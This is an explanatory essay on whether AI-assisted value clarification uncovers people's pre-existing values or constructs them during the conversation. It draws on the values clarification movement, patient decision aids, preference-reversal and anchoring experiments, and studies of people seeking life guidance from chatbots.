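# Whether AI-assisted value clarification discovers or constructs people's values

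## What value clarification is and what the dispute is about

Value clarification is structured help in working out which values bear on a decision and how much each matters. Teachers and counsellors have practised it since the 1960s, designers of medical decision aids took it up later, and people now look for something like it in conversations with AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. The word "clarification" implies that people already hold these values and only need to see them clearly. Psychologists who study judgement have questioned this because people's answers about what they want can change with how they are asked. So when someone says after such a conversation that loyalty matters more to them than their career, it is an open question whether they discovered this or the conversation helped make it true.

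*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes the kind of decision at issue. An employer offers someone a better-paid job in another city, but their partner prefers the city where they live now. The person asks an AI what to weigh, and the AI sets out considerations on both sides and leaves the choice to them.

### Values, preferences and priorities

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as loyalty or achievement. A preference ranks particular options, such as taking a new job over staying in the current one. The same value can lead to opposite preferences. Someone who prizes security might take the job for the salary, or refuse it because moving would cost their partner a steady income. Medical researchers use the word "value" more loosely. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) counts anything that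 matters to a patient in a health decision, from feelings about a treatment to religious belief. The narrower sense suits this dispute better, because the dispute is about whether a particular answer reflects something general and lasting.

Most people with such an offer care about both their career and their partner but lack a ranking of the two. Psychologists use the term value priority for the weight a person gives one value relative to their other values at a given time. Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires dominate the field, recommends measuring it by subtracting a person's average rating across all values from their rating of each one. Someone who rates everything 5 out of 6 then has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), achievement had an average rating of 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly above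 the midpoint, but scored −0.76 after the subtraction. Participants thought achievement was somewhat like them, but the average value was a good deal more like them. A value's priority can therefore fall because another value has risen, even if the person cares no less about the first.

Rahman and colleagues also distinguish two timescales. A person's broad hierarchy of values usually changes over years, while the priorities active during a single judgement respond to the situation. Someone could therefore value loyalty and achievement fairly steadily and still rank them differently in two situations in the same week.

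Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state their values or preferences, from one survey item to a long conversation. Value clarification always involves elicitation, but its purpose is to help people understand their own answers better rather than to record them, as a pollster does.

### From the classroom to the chatbot

The practice got its name in American schools. Kirschenbaum, a later leader of the movement, writes in *Re-introducing values clarification to the helping professions* that the educator Louis Raths noticed that pupils who seemed apathetic, flighty or over-conforming became more purposeful when someone asked them to reflect on their goals. In *Values and teaching*, Raths, Harmin and Simon (1966) turned this into a classroom method. The teacher was to ask questions that got pupils thinking about ideas they already had, and to keep every hint of "good" or "right"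 out of the questions. The background was the work of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. As Dabdoub (2021) recounts in *Apuntes para una historia de la Clarificación de valores*, Rogers held that children begin with a sound sense of what they value and lose touch with it as they take over the values of schools, churches and governments.

The method's own definition of a value fits badly with the theory of discovery this seems to imply. Raths and his co-authors counted something as a value only if the person had chosen it freely, from alternatives, and after considering them; prized it; affirmed it publicly; acted on it; and done so repeatedly. Anything that failed to meet all seven criteria was a "value indicator", and the teacher's task was to help turn indicators into values. By this standard, a pupil who arrived with a vague fondness for fairness did not yet hold it as a value. In 1973 Kirschenbaum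 and Simon reordered the seven criteria and renamed them "processes", which Dabdoub reads as a move from verifying values to discovering them, but the movement never settled which it was doing.

Another early criticism, made by Kazepides (1977) in *The Logic of Values Clarification*, was that the supposedly neutral teacher's own beliefs and position "determine, to a great extent, the important questions asked". In an example Kazepides took from Raths's book, a teacher asks a class whether there are alternatives to being honest or dishonest on tests, collects four possibilities on the board, and invites each pupil to consider which they prefer. The teacher then announces that pupils must be honest on tests in this class anyway, and a pupil objects that this is telling them what to value. Nobody in the exchange mentions a less obvious influence, which is that the teacher had already turned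 honesty into one option out of four by asking for alternatives.

The method was very popular in the 1970s, when Raths's book sold nearly half a million copies, but it had fallen into disrepute by the early 1980s. A 1978 review of more than ten studies could not show that the method affected pupils' self-esteem or the values they developed. Kirschenbaum himself eventually decided that its "fatal flaw" was assuming people had enough decency and intuitive sense of right and wrong inside them to choose well once someone helped them look. Counsellors and therapists continued to use the method's techniques.

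In medicine, value clarification has a more practical aim. Some treatment choices have no best answer for everyone, so patient decision aids (booklets or websites that prepare people for such choices) are meant to help match the treatment to what the patient cares about. The international body that sets standards for these aids was founded in 2003, and clarifying values is one of its eleven core domains (Stacey and Volk, 2021, *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*). Its 2005 guidance referred to helping patients "clarify and communicate the personal value of options". *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) replaced this with a definition about helping patients evaluate options, or features of options, to identify the one they prefer. The later wording implies less strongly that the value already existed, and the same review gives a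 reason for caution. Over the few hours it took to use a decision aid, almost all the men in one study of early-stage prostate cancer changed which treatment features they named as affecting their decision, even though they had already talked to two specialists. But they may have been learning about the treatments, and their values could have stayed the same.

Witteman and colleagues list thirteen kinds of explicit method and have compared some of them in a pooled analysis of trials. The methods range from listing pros and cons to the "standard gamble", in which a patient chooses between living in a given state of health and taking a gamble that leads to either full health or immediate death. Open discussion, with or without a list of topics, is near the unstructured end of the range, as is a conversation with a language model.

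Such conversations are now common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of a million sampled conversations with the company's model Claude, people sought guidance on what to do in their own lives, and 26% of those conversations were about work and careers. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which people describe using chatbots to think through moral dilemmas and the purpose of their lives. Not all of this is clarification. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) separates requests for a decision from requests for options and their consequences. In two public collections of conversations, people wanted the decision itself in about 45% of requests about choosing an action. Among 52 people who donated their chat histories, requests for a decision became more common over time and requests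 for options less common. People who ask what is worth weighing, and mean to decide for themselves, are asking for less, but influence is also hardest to see in their requests.

### Inside the conversation

Suppose the person with the job offer opens with the question that Rahman and colleagues used to start every conversation in their experiment: "what are the main things worth weighing here?" The AI can answer at once or ask a question first. Cheng and colleagues note that language models rarely ask for clarification where a human would. An immediate answer has to fill the gaps with assumptions that the person doesn't see, for example that they must either take the job or refuse it, when a delayed start or a few months of commuting might be possible.

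The AI then chooses which considerations to raise. It might mention salary, seniority, the partner's work, friends, and the chance of a similar offer later. The person can see this list but not what the AI left out, such as an ageing parent nearby or whether they would enjoy the work. The AI's wording can also affect how a consideration comes across. "Your partner's reluctance" and "the life you have built together" may refer to the same fact, but only the first sounds like an obstacle. The amount of material varies by product too. Across three commercial models, the median length of the first reply to that same opening message ranged from 87 to 191 words.

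The AI then follows up, perhaps by asking how the person would feel in five years if they had turned the job down, or how the partner would feel in five years if they had gone. Both are fair questions, but they bring up different memories and feelings, and the person answers only the one the AI asks.

After several exchanges, the AI offers a summary, perhaps that growth matters most to the person and that they worry about being unfair to their partner. To produce this, it has treated some remarks as evidence of a value and others as passing complaints. It has also reworded the remarks. The person may have said "I don't want to do this without her", which states what they want, but the summary describes it as a worry.

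Finally, the AI asks whether its account sounds right, which gives the person one account to accept or reject. The AI could have offered two accounts with different rankings and asked which was closer, but the person probably won't notice that it didn't.

None of this requires a recommendation or any intention to steer. Rahman and colleagues instructed their models never to tell people what to recommend and never to settle the matter. They observe that a model in that role still selects considerations, frames them and gives each a certain amount of attention. A human counsellor makes the same choices, and no advisor could say anything without making some of them.

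### Three umpires

There are three ways to understand what a person is doing when they say "my relationship comes first." *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's review of experiments on choice, opens with a passage in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compare these views to three baseball umpires. The first says, "I call them as I see them." On this view, values exist as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second claims to call them as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, values are commonly formed in the process of asking. Tversky and Thaler thought the third view best fitted the research they had reviewed.

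If people have values but can misjudge them, as they can misjudge a temperature, an AI might help correct their mistakes by asking a good series of questions. If they know their values as well as they know the multiplication table, the AI can do little except write them down. If people form their values only when a situation calls for them, the person with the job offer may have had no ranking of career and relationship until the conversation required one.

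Economists can challenge the idea that a preference is simply read off. Standard theories of rational choice assume two kinds of invariance. Description invariance requires that a preference stay the same when someone describes the same options differently. If the person would take the job when the AI calls it "a 20% raise with a move", they should also take it when the AI calls it "a move with a 20% raise". Procedure invariance requires that a preference stay the same under an equivalent method of asking. Slovic states it for gambles: a person should prefer a bet *B* to a sum of money *X* exactly when they value *B* at more than *X*. For the job, let *R* be the smallest raise for which the person says they would move. They should then accept any raise above *R* and decline any raise below it. If they name $20,000 as their minimum but, asked separately, say yes to $15,000, their answers violate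 procedure invariance.

Experimenters have found many failures of both kinds. When two thermometers disagree, a doctor can check them against a third instrument or the known boiling point of water, but there is no such standard for the two answers about the raise. One might decide that the yes to $15,000 is the real preference and the $20,000 an exaggeration, though the answers themselves give no grounds for that. Slovic cautions that calling a bet "overpriced" relative to a choice does not make the choice the true preference. If equivalent questions produce different orderings, it is hard to say which ordering existed before the questions were asked.

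Still, a failure of invariance does not prove that the person had no value to discover, just as inaccurate thermometers do not prove that a patient has no temperature. The two principles also concern preferences between options, and a person could be firmly attached to both their work and their partner without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other.

### What the dispute is and is not about

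People arguing about this subject often conflate three questions: whether the value existed before the dialogue, whether the report of it is accurate, and whether the influence was acceptable. The answers can differ. Suppose the person has put loyalty first for twenty years, but the AI describes them as ambitious after several remarks about salary, and the person is tired and agrees. The value existed before the dialogue, but the report is wrong. Or suppose they had never ranked the two, and came to put the relationship first while answering the question about the next five years. If they then say so, their report is accurate about what they value now, even though the ranking didn't exist before the dialogue.

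Whether a way of clarifying values is acceptable is a separate question from whether it discovers or constructs them. An AI might bring out a loyalty the person really had by inventing a statistic about couples who separate after a move. The person's report of that loyalty would be true, but they would have been deceived. But a friend's blunt question might leave someone with a priority they never had before, and few people would call that an abuse.

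The question about existence also requires specifying what is supposed to have existed. Loyalty and achievement almost certainly mattered to this person before they typed anything. It is much less certain that they already had a priority between the two precise enough to settle this move, and the following positions disagree mostly about such priorities.

The discovery view holds that people's values exist before the dialogue and that good questions uncover them, with some error. The construction view holds that people largely assemble their stated values during the dialogue, from cues it supplies. The articulation view holds that people begin with something real but indefinite, which they can put into words more or less accurately, and that putting it into words also changes it.

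## The view that values are already there to be found

Anyone who holds the discovery view has to explain why people give such inconsistent answers about values they supposedly already have. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, the economist Charles Plott (1996) proposed what he called the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have coherent preferences but must learn what they are through reflection, practice and feedback. As Sugden (2024) summarises the argument in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, biases can affect people when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough experience and enough at stake they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences.

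On this account, the contradictory answers about the raise are mistakes caused by inexperience. The person may never have had to put a price on moving before, and after a few such offers the $20,000 and $15,000 figures should converge. Plott's hypothesis therefore makes the testable prediction that contradictions will become rarer as people gain experience.

Plott was writing about choices between options in markets and committees, but the idea extends naturally to values such as loyalty. Someone who has turned down evening work for years to be at home may have put their family first without ever having to say so.

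### Learning one's own tastes

Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, distinguish two kinds of learning from experience. In institutional learning, people find out how a procedure works, and in value learning, they find out what they like. A newcomer to an auction may ask too high a price because they think they are haggling, and stop doing so once they understand the rules. But someone who has never eaten a particular vegetable has to taste it to learn whether they like it, however well they understand the rules for buying it.

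Both kinds of learning matter in a conversation with an AI. When the AI asks what matters most, the person with the job offer may assume they have to name one thing, and say "my career". Two exchanges later they realise they can say "my career, as long as we stay together". They now understand the question better, but their values may not have changed. If they have never lived apart from their partner or managed a team, though, the AI cannot teach them what that is like by rephrasing the question.

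In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) built a formal model of value learning. Their consumer, Alice, has fixed tastes from birth but starts with only a guess about how much she would enjoy each good. Once she has consumed a minimum amount of a good, she knows exactly how much she likes it and never forgets. The economists made learning this easy to show that it can still fail.

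It fails because trying something new means giving up something else. In a simple case, a familiar good is always on sale and gives Alice *z* units of enjoyment. She expects a new good at the same price to give her *g*, which is less than *z*. If she tries one unit, she gives up *z* − *g* in expected enjoyment today. But she can keep buying the new good if it turns out better than the familiar one, and switch back if it turns out worse, so she may gain in every later period. She tries the new good when the expected value of those later gains, discounted for delay, is greater than *z* − *g*. Since the gains are finite, she will never try a good if *g* is low enough, even if she would have loved it.

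In a second paper with the same title, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) put 646 people in Alice's position with an online game in which bread was always worth 65 points a unit. Each of several invented fruits had a fixed value between 50 and 80, which the players didn't know, and a starting guess that was off by a random amount. Players would try a fruit worth 55 if the guess was 75, and so correct the mistake, but they might never try a fruit worth 75 if the guess was 55, because it looked worse than bread. After the first few rounds, players contradicted their earlier choices less and less. Yet only 15.9% of those who played ten rounds, and 50.2% of those who played twenty, had tried everything by the end. On average, the fruits that the twenty-round players had not tried were worth about 15 points more than the players believed.

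The game shows how a search for hidden tastes would go if people had them, but it cannot show that real people do, because the experimenters assigned the values. The result weakens the case for treating steady answers as a sign of self-knowledge, since answers can also become steady because people have stopped looking. The job offer has several of the features that make learning unlikely in the model: moving to another city is expensive, the chance comes rarely, and nobody can do it in small amounts.

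### Practice and consistency

Most of the evidence for Plott's prediction comes from experiments with bets. People often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down, which psychologists call a preference reversal. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes several attempts to train people out of this. The harshest, by Chu and Chu (1990), took money from people whose choices and prices conflicted. Suppose someone prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but prices the long shot at £4 and the safe bet at £3. A trader can sell them the long shot for £4, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for £3, which leaves them £1 poorer and with no bet. People who went through such cycles soon stopped contradicting themselves, and the effect carried over to new bets.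 Cox and Grether (1996) used a gentler method, repeated auctions in which people saw the market price, and also found somewhat fewer reversals by the end.

People who lose money learn that their answers should match, but not which answer was wrong. In a later experiment of the same kind, people became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the long shot. A defender of discovery could argue that the choice had been right and the price wrong, but losing money on a long shot may simply have made people wary of long shots.

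Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, avoided this problem by giving no feedback. They showed 308 people the same 15 sets of lotteries five times each, and let them put off a choice at a small expected cost. By the last round, 57.5% of participants made choices that fitted a single ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice the share in the first round. Participants had no market price to copy and no penalty to avoid, so this is good evidence that practice alone can make people more consistent. But according to Delaney and colleagues, van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) found that repetition reduced one well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles only when people also received feedback.

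The discovery view predicts growing consistency, but a defender of construction can predict it too. *Constructing Stable Preferences* describes how experienced buyers of pushchairs have settled how much features such as weight matter to them, and attributes this to a process of consolidation. The discovery view is right only if practice leads people to a preference they already had. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants could have been finding a ranking they already had or forming a new one.

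Evidence about values themselves is better in this respect. A person's broad hierarchy of values stays fairly stable over the years, though their priorities in a single judgement vary more. If someone ranks loyalty near the top in answers given years apart, to different people and in different moods, no single conversation can have created that ranking. Delaney and colleagues cite a similar contrast in Chuang and Schechter (2015), who found that people's preferences in developing countries were very unstable over the years, except when surveys asked them to describe their own social preferences. People's general descriptions of themselves may therefore be more stable than their particular choices. That supports the view that broad values are discovered, but a lasting attachment to both loyalty and achievement does not settle which should decide this move.

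### Choices and written descriptions

People may also know what they want and be bad at saying it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well an AI could predict people's choices from their earlier choices and from their written instructions. They had 267 adults in the United States make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then write instructions for an AI that would choose lotteries for them. Participants could look back at their choices as they wrote, and the AI's decisions could affect their pay. They then made 13 new, similar choices. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 each person's earlier choices and another copy the person's instructions, and counted how often each copy predicted the new choices correctly.

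The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy with the instructions and 65% for a copy with no information about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions if they were informative, such as choices between lotteries of similar value. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%.

Ellis and Huang think this largely shows a preference that participants had not managed to put into words. Their best evidence is that when they had Claude write a set of instructions from each person's 13 choices, these predicted the new choices 73% of the time, about as well as the choices themselves. The information could therefore be put into words, but the participants hadn't done so. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's. The quality of the writer also mattered. Accuracy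 was 71% when GPT-5.4 both wrote the instructions and made the predictions.

A defender of the construction view could accept all of these numbers. People made the old and new choices in the same format and in a session of about half an hour. If they work out each answer on the spot with the same rule of thumb, their earlier answers will predict their later ones even if they have no lasting preference. The test also favoured choices over words, because it measured success by further choices. If someone wrote "avoid risk" and then gambled, the instructions counted as a failure, though the person might have called the gamble a lapse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear where words and choices differ, for example because of impatience.

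Participants who more often broke the standard rules of rational choice were harder to predict from either source, particularly from their instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Another possible explanation is that their preferences were less settled. The experiment shows that people's descriptions of what they want can leave out regularities in what they choose, but it doesn't show where those regularities come from.

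### When the market supplies the answer

*Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) offered another explanation, called shaping, for why experience makes people more consistent. People may start with only a vague idea of what something is worth to them and treat the last market price as a cue.

Shaping can look very much like discovery. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but this gap tends to shrink in repeated auctions. In many of these auctions, the second-highest bid sets the buying price, which is therefore above most bids, and buyers who move towards it raise theirs. The second-lowest asking price sets the selling price, and sellers who move towards it lower theirs. Buying and selling prices then converge even if nobody has learned anything about their own tastes. Cox and Grether's auctions worked this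 way, and participants' asking prices did follow earlier market prices.

In their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues removed this slant by setting the price at the median. They had 175 students trade two bets over six rounds, one with a 19% chance of £18 and the other with an 81% chance of £4. The gap between buying and selling prices still shrank, which supports Plott, but preference reversals did not become rarer. Students' choices between the bets contradicted their first-round selling prices in 59 cases and their sixth-round selling prices in 61. Plott's defenders can reply that a market corrects only mistakes that cost traders money, so a student who overprices a bet but would have kept it anyway does not learn from the mistake. But that also limits how much people should expect to learn about themselves from markets.

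Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested the two explanations more directly. Two hundred students tasted a mixture of vinegar and the soft drink Lucozade, then stated how much money they would want for drinking 60 ml of it. They did this over six rounds in random groups of five or seven, each with its own market price. Because the groups were random, their average bids should have stayed similar if the students were discovering private tastes. If they were instead following prices, each student's bid should have moved part of the way towards their group's last price, and the groups should have diverged. Differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in bids in the first round and 57% in the sixth. The students had no good reason to follow the price, since nobody could resell the drink and other people's dislike of it was little guide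 to one's own.

The evidence for shaping is mixed. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*, also looked for a pull towards earlier prices, and Tufano reports that they found no significant sign of one. But Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, later found that people's valuations shifted systematically with both the prices they had been led to expect and the prices they saw. A better reply for the discovery view is that few people have a settled price for drinking vinegar, whereas most have years of experience of their own loyalties. This reply supports the discovery view for values that people have often acted on, but it offers little support when someone must weigh a familiar relationship against a kind of work they have never done.

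### The self inside the person

In a 1996 comment that Sugden quotes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a more basic objection to Plott's theory, which was that it assumed people were still rational underneath when they behaved irrationally. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explained illusions but took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and psychologists can learn from that mistake how people judge distance correctly in clear weather. Kahneman thought consistent choices likewise need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

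Sugden later raised this objection against Kahneman himself. Kahneman supported "libertarian paternalism", the policy of arranging people's options so that they more easily choose what they would want to choose. Sugden argued that this also assumes a consistent "true self" inside an inconsistent person. In a 2015 email exchange, Kahneman replied that people often have their own view of which circumstances, such as being calm and having time to think, bring out their real preferences. He described an informal test with two questions: whether to buy a new theatre ticket after losing the first, and whether to buy a ticket after losing the same sum in cash. People who heard the lost-ticket question first often said no, then changed to yes when they heard the lost-cash question. People who heard the lost-cash question first said yes and kept to it. Kahneman inferred that people trusted their answer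 about the cash more.

He also admitted that this sometimes fails. He wrote that "preference is gone" once he had shown people their conflicting answers to a problem about saving lives. They were dumbfounded and could not say which answer was truly theirs.

Kahneman's position is easier to defend than Plott's because it requires only that a person can, in a particular case, steadily judge one of their answers to be more their own, not that they have a complete and consistent ranking. Sugden doubts that people do this as reliably as Kahneman believed, since their opinions about their true selves may also depend on circumstances. For example, after a good evening with their partner, the person with the job offer might feel that their ambition came from their parents and was never really theirs, but on a dull Monday at work they might feel the same about their caution.

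### What a good instrument would do

The person with the job offer may well have put their relationship first for years and still fail to say so when an AI asks. If so, better questions could reveal that priority. But the AI cannot supply the repeated feedback that Plott relied on, because the person will accept or refuse this job only once and will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

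The AI could ask about hard choices the person has already made. Asking whether they would like a higher salary would reveal almost nothing, much like the easy lotteries in Ellis and Huang's study. The AI would learn more by asking whether they once turned down a promotion to keep their weekends free, as long as it also asked why and whether they are glad they did. It cannot rely on the person to know whether their past choices or their description of themselves represents them better. Among Ellis and Huang's participants for whom one source was more accurate, only 56% picked that source, which was not significantly better than guessing.

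It would also have to separate the person's guesses from what they have learned by experience. "I'd hate living there" is a guess if they have only spent a weekend in the city. By Delaney and colleagues' reasoning, people's remaining mistakes about things they haven't tried are more likely to be too gloomy than too hopeful, because they never test the gloomy ones. The AI could suggest a week in the city, or a day with the new team, before treating such a remark as evidence of what the person values.

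The AI should avoid suggesting an answer. If it mentions that most people would want a 20% raise to move, a person with only a vague idea of their own minimum may settle near that figure. The AI could first ask for the person's own figure without suggesting a number, then ask again on another day. If the answers conflict, it can show the person both and ask which they stand by. If they can't say, they may have no ranking of career and relationship for the AI to find, and the AI should tell them so instead of choosing a ranking for its summary.

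## The view that values are made in the asking

The construction view holds that people facing an important, complex and unfamiliar decision normally have no ranking of values such as career and relationship, whereas the discovery view treats such people as exceptions. Slovic, who counts choices about jobs and careers among such decisions, argues that people have no "master list" of preferences to consult and work out an answer on the spot. The evidence comes from experiments in which people contradicted themselves in a direction that psychologists had predicted.

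### The Las Vegas bets

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein observed that people attended to different features of a gamble depending on how they had to answer. The odds mattered most when people rated gambles or chose between them, but the sums of money mattered most when they named a price. The psychologists reasoned that they could therefore design pairs of bets in which people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They later tested this at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using 25-cent chips.

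In a typical pair, the "P bet" gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The "$ bet" gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. On average, the two were worth the same:

- P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips
- $ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) ≈ 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips

A player can reasonably prefer one of two bets with the same average payoff. A cautious player could sensibly choose the P bet and ask more for it, and a player who enjoyed long shots could choose the $ bet and ask more for that. Each player chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they asked more for the $ bet about 88% of the time. Among players who had chosen the P bet, 87% still asked more for the $ bet.

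These two percentages are almost the same, so knowing which bet a player chose barely helped predict which one they would price higher. Careless mistakes cannot explain this, because they should produce contradictions in both directions, and at most about one in nine of the players who chose the $ bet put a higher price on the P bet.

Economists were sceptical, including Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. In 1979 he and David Grether ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier studies, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists. They added real incentives and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Economists eliminated them only later, in markets that repeated the task and harshly penalised inconsistency.

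### Circular preferences or unequal questions

A preference reversal could have two causes. People's preferences might be circular, so that they prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to some sum of cash, and that sum to the P bet. Such preferences would be strange, but people could have had them before the experiment and reported them accurately. Or people might rank the two bets differently depending on which question they are asked, which is a failure of procedure invariance.

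Slovic explains that in 1990 he, Tversky and Kahneman found a way to distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose a player chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but asks 8 chips for the P bet and 14 for the $ bet. The experimenter picks a sum between the two prices, say 10 chips, and offers the player a choice between that sum and each bet.

| $ bet or 10 chips? | P bet or 10 chips? | Diagnosis |
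| --- | --- | --- |
| $ bet | 10 chips | Preferences run in a circle |
| 10 chips | 10 chips | Player overpriced the $ bet |
| $ bet | P bet | Player underpriced the P bet |
| 10 chips | P bet | Player did both |

In the first row, the player's prices agree with their choices, and the fault lies in the preferences themselves. In the other rows, at least one price conflicts with a choice. A player who asked 14 chips for the $ bet but would rather have 10 chips than the bet has given two incompatible answers about the same bet.

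Between 40% and 50% of responses in the 1990 study were reversals. Only 10% of these were circular, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals. Failures of procedure invariance are much worse for the discovery view than circular preferences would have been, because these failures mean that people's rankings changed with the method of asking.

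### Answers that lean towards the scale

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, proposed that people overprice long shots because they start with the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little for everything else. For the $ bet, they start at 79 chips and work down towards 9, and tend to stop too early. For the P bet, they start at 12, so stopping early affects the price less. A choice between the two bets offers no such starting point, so the large prize has less influence.

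Slovic and others later broadened this into the compatibility hypothesis, which holds that people give more weight to a feature when it is on the same scale as the answer. When people price a bet, the prize is already in dollars, but they have to convert the odds into money, which takes effort and introduces error. The answer's scale also draws their attention to features that match it.

The hypothesis makes predictions beyond casino bets, and several have held up. If reversals arise because prices and prizes are both in money, they should be rarer when the prizes are not money. They fell from 41% to 24% when people could win things such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals should also occur without risk. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one. Schkade and Johnson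 (1989) used a computer to track what people looked at and found that those who reversed their preferences had spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

Choices have a bias of their own, so trusting them and ignoring prices would not solve the problem. In one problem, people chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% picked that one. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his co-authors call this the prominence effect, in which the more important feature counts for more when people choose between options than when they match one option to another. "It saves more lives" is a good reason to give for a choice,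 and it spares people from deciding how much money a life is worth.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Even when the method of asking stays the same, people can give very different answers depending on a number they have just considered. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Psychologists call such a starting number an anchor.

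Yet the students largely agreed on which products were worth more. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness", which they explain by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary wine and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one. A price of $25 falls within both ranges, so the ranges don't determine whether they would pay it, but they have to answer. If they say yes to the ordinary wine at $25, they must then value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Their later answers can all be consistent with the first even if the first was arbitrary.

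In a further experiment, Ariely and colleagues tested whether the first answer has this special role. They asked 44 students whether they would listen again to each of three unpleasant sounds for a given payment, then had them name the lowest payment they would accept. Half heard the suggested payments in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and half in the reverse order. By the third sound, both groups had heard the same three figures. The group that had started with 90 cents then asked for 63 cents on average, while the group that had just heard "90 cents" asked for 45, which suggests that the latest figure did not matter most.

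The effect also appeared without money. When students compared the same kind of noise with drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those whose first question mentioned three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that people sometimes have no pre-existing sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

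Later studies of anchoring found weaker and less consistent effects on prices. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 of them and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early studies had suggested, so the threefold difference in keyboard prices is probably not typical. But they also found larger effects outside the laboratory and when the anchor was not random, and most figures that come up in a conversation would not be random. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued that the results of one supposed failure to replicate the anchoring finding were entirely consistent with it.

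The experiments by Ariely and colleagues also contain some evidence for the discovery view. The anchor did not change where students ranked the unpleasant sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that their milk had gone off. It also did not significantly affect whether they preferred the sound to having a finger squeezed in a vice. People could apparently say which of two things was worse without having a fixed rate for trading one for the other.

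### Weights that follow the choice

A third process works without a change of method or an anchor. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied it with a choice between two jobs. They first asked 80 students how desirable they found various job features, and how important the commute, office, holidays and salary were to them. After an unrelated task, the students read about offers from two department store chains. Splendor had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid slightly below average and gave little holiday. Bonnie's Best paid $1,400 more and gave more holiday, but had a 40-minute commute and a cubicle.

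Half the students read that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and the other half read the opposite. Most chose the company in the better location, 92% when that was Splendor and 72% when it was Bonnie's Best. The students then rated the same features again. Those who had chosen Splendor now rated the office and the commute as more important than the others did, although the two groups' earlier ratings had not differed reliably. A pleasant neighbourhood is a good reason to take a job, but it has no bearing on how much a private office matters.

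Simon and colleagues call these changes coherence shifts. In their explanation, the reasons and the decision influence each other. Splendor's short commute makes the student lean slightly towards that job. This leaning makes the short commute seem better and the low salary less serious, which strengthens the leaning. The process continues until one job looks clearly better and the student can choose with confidence.

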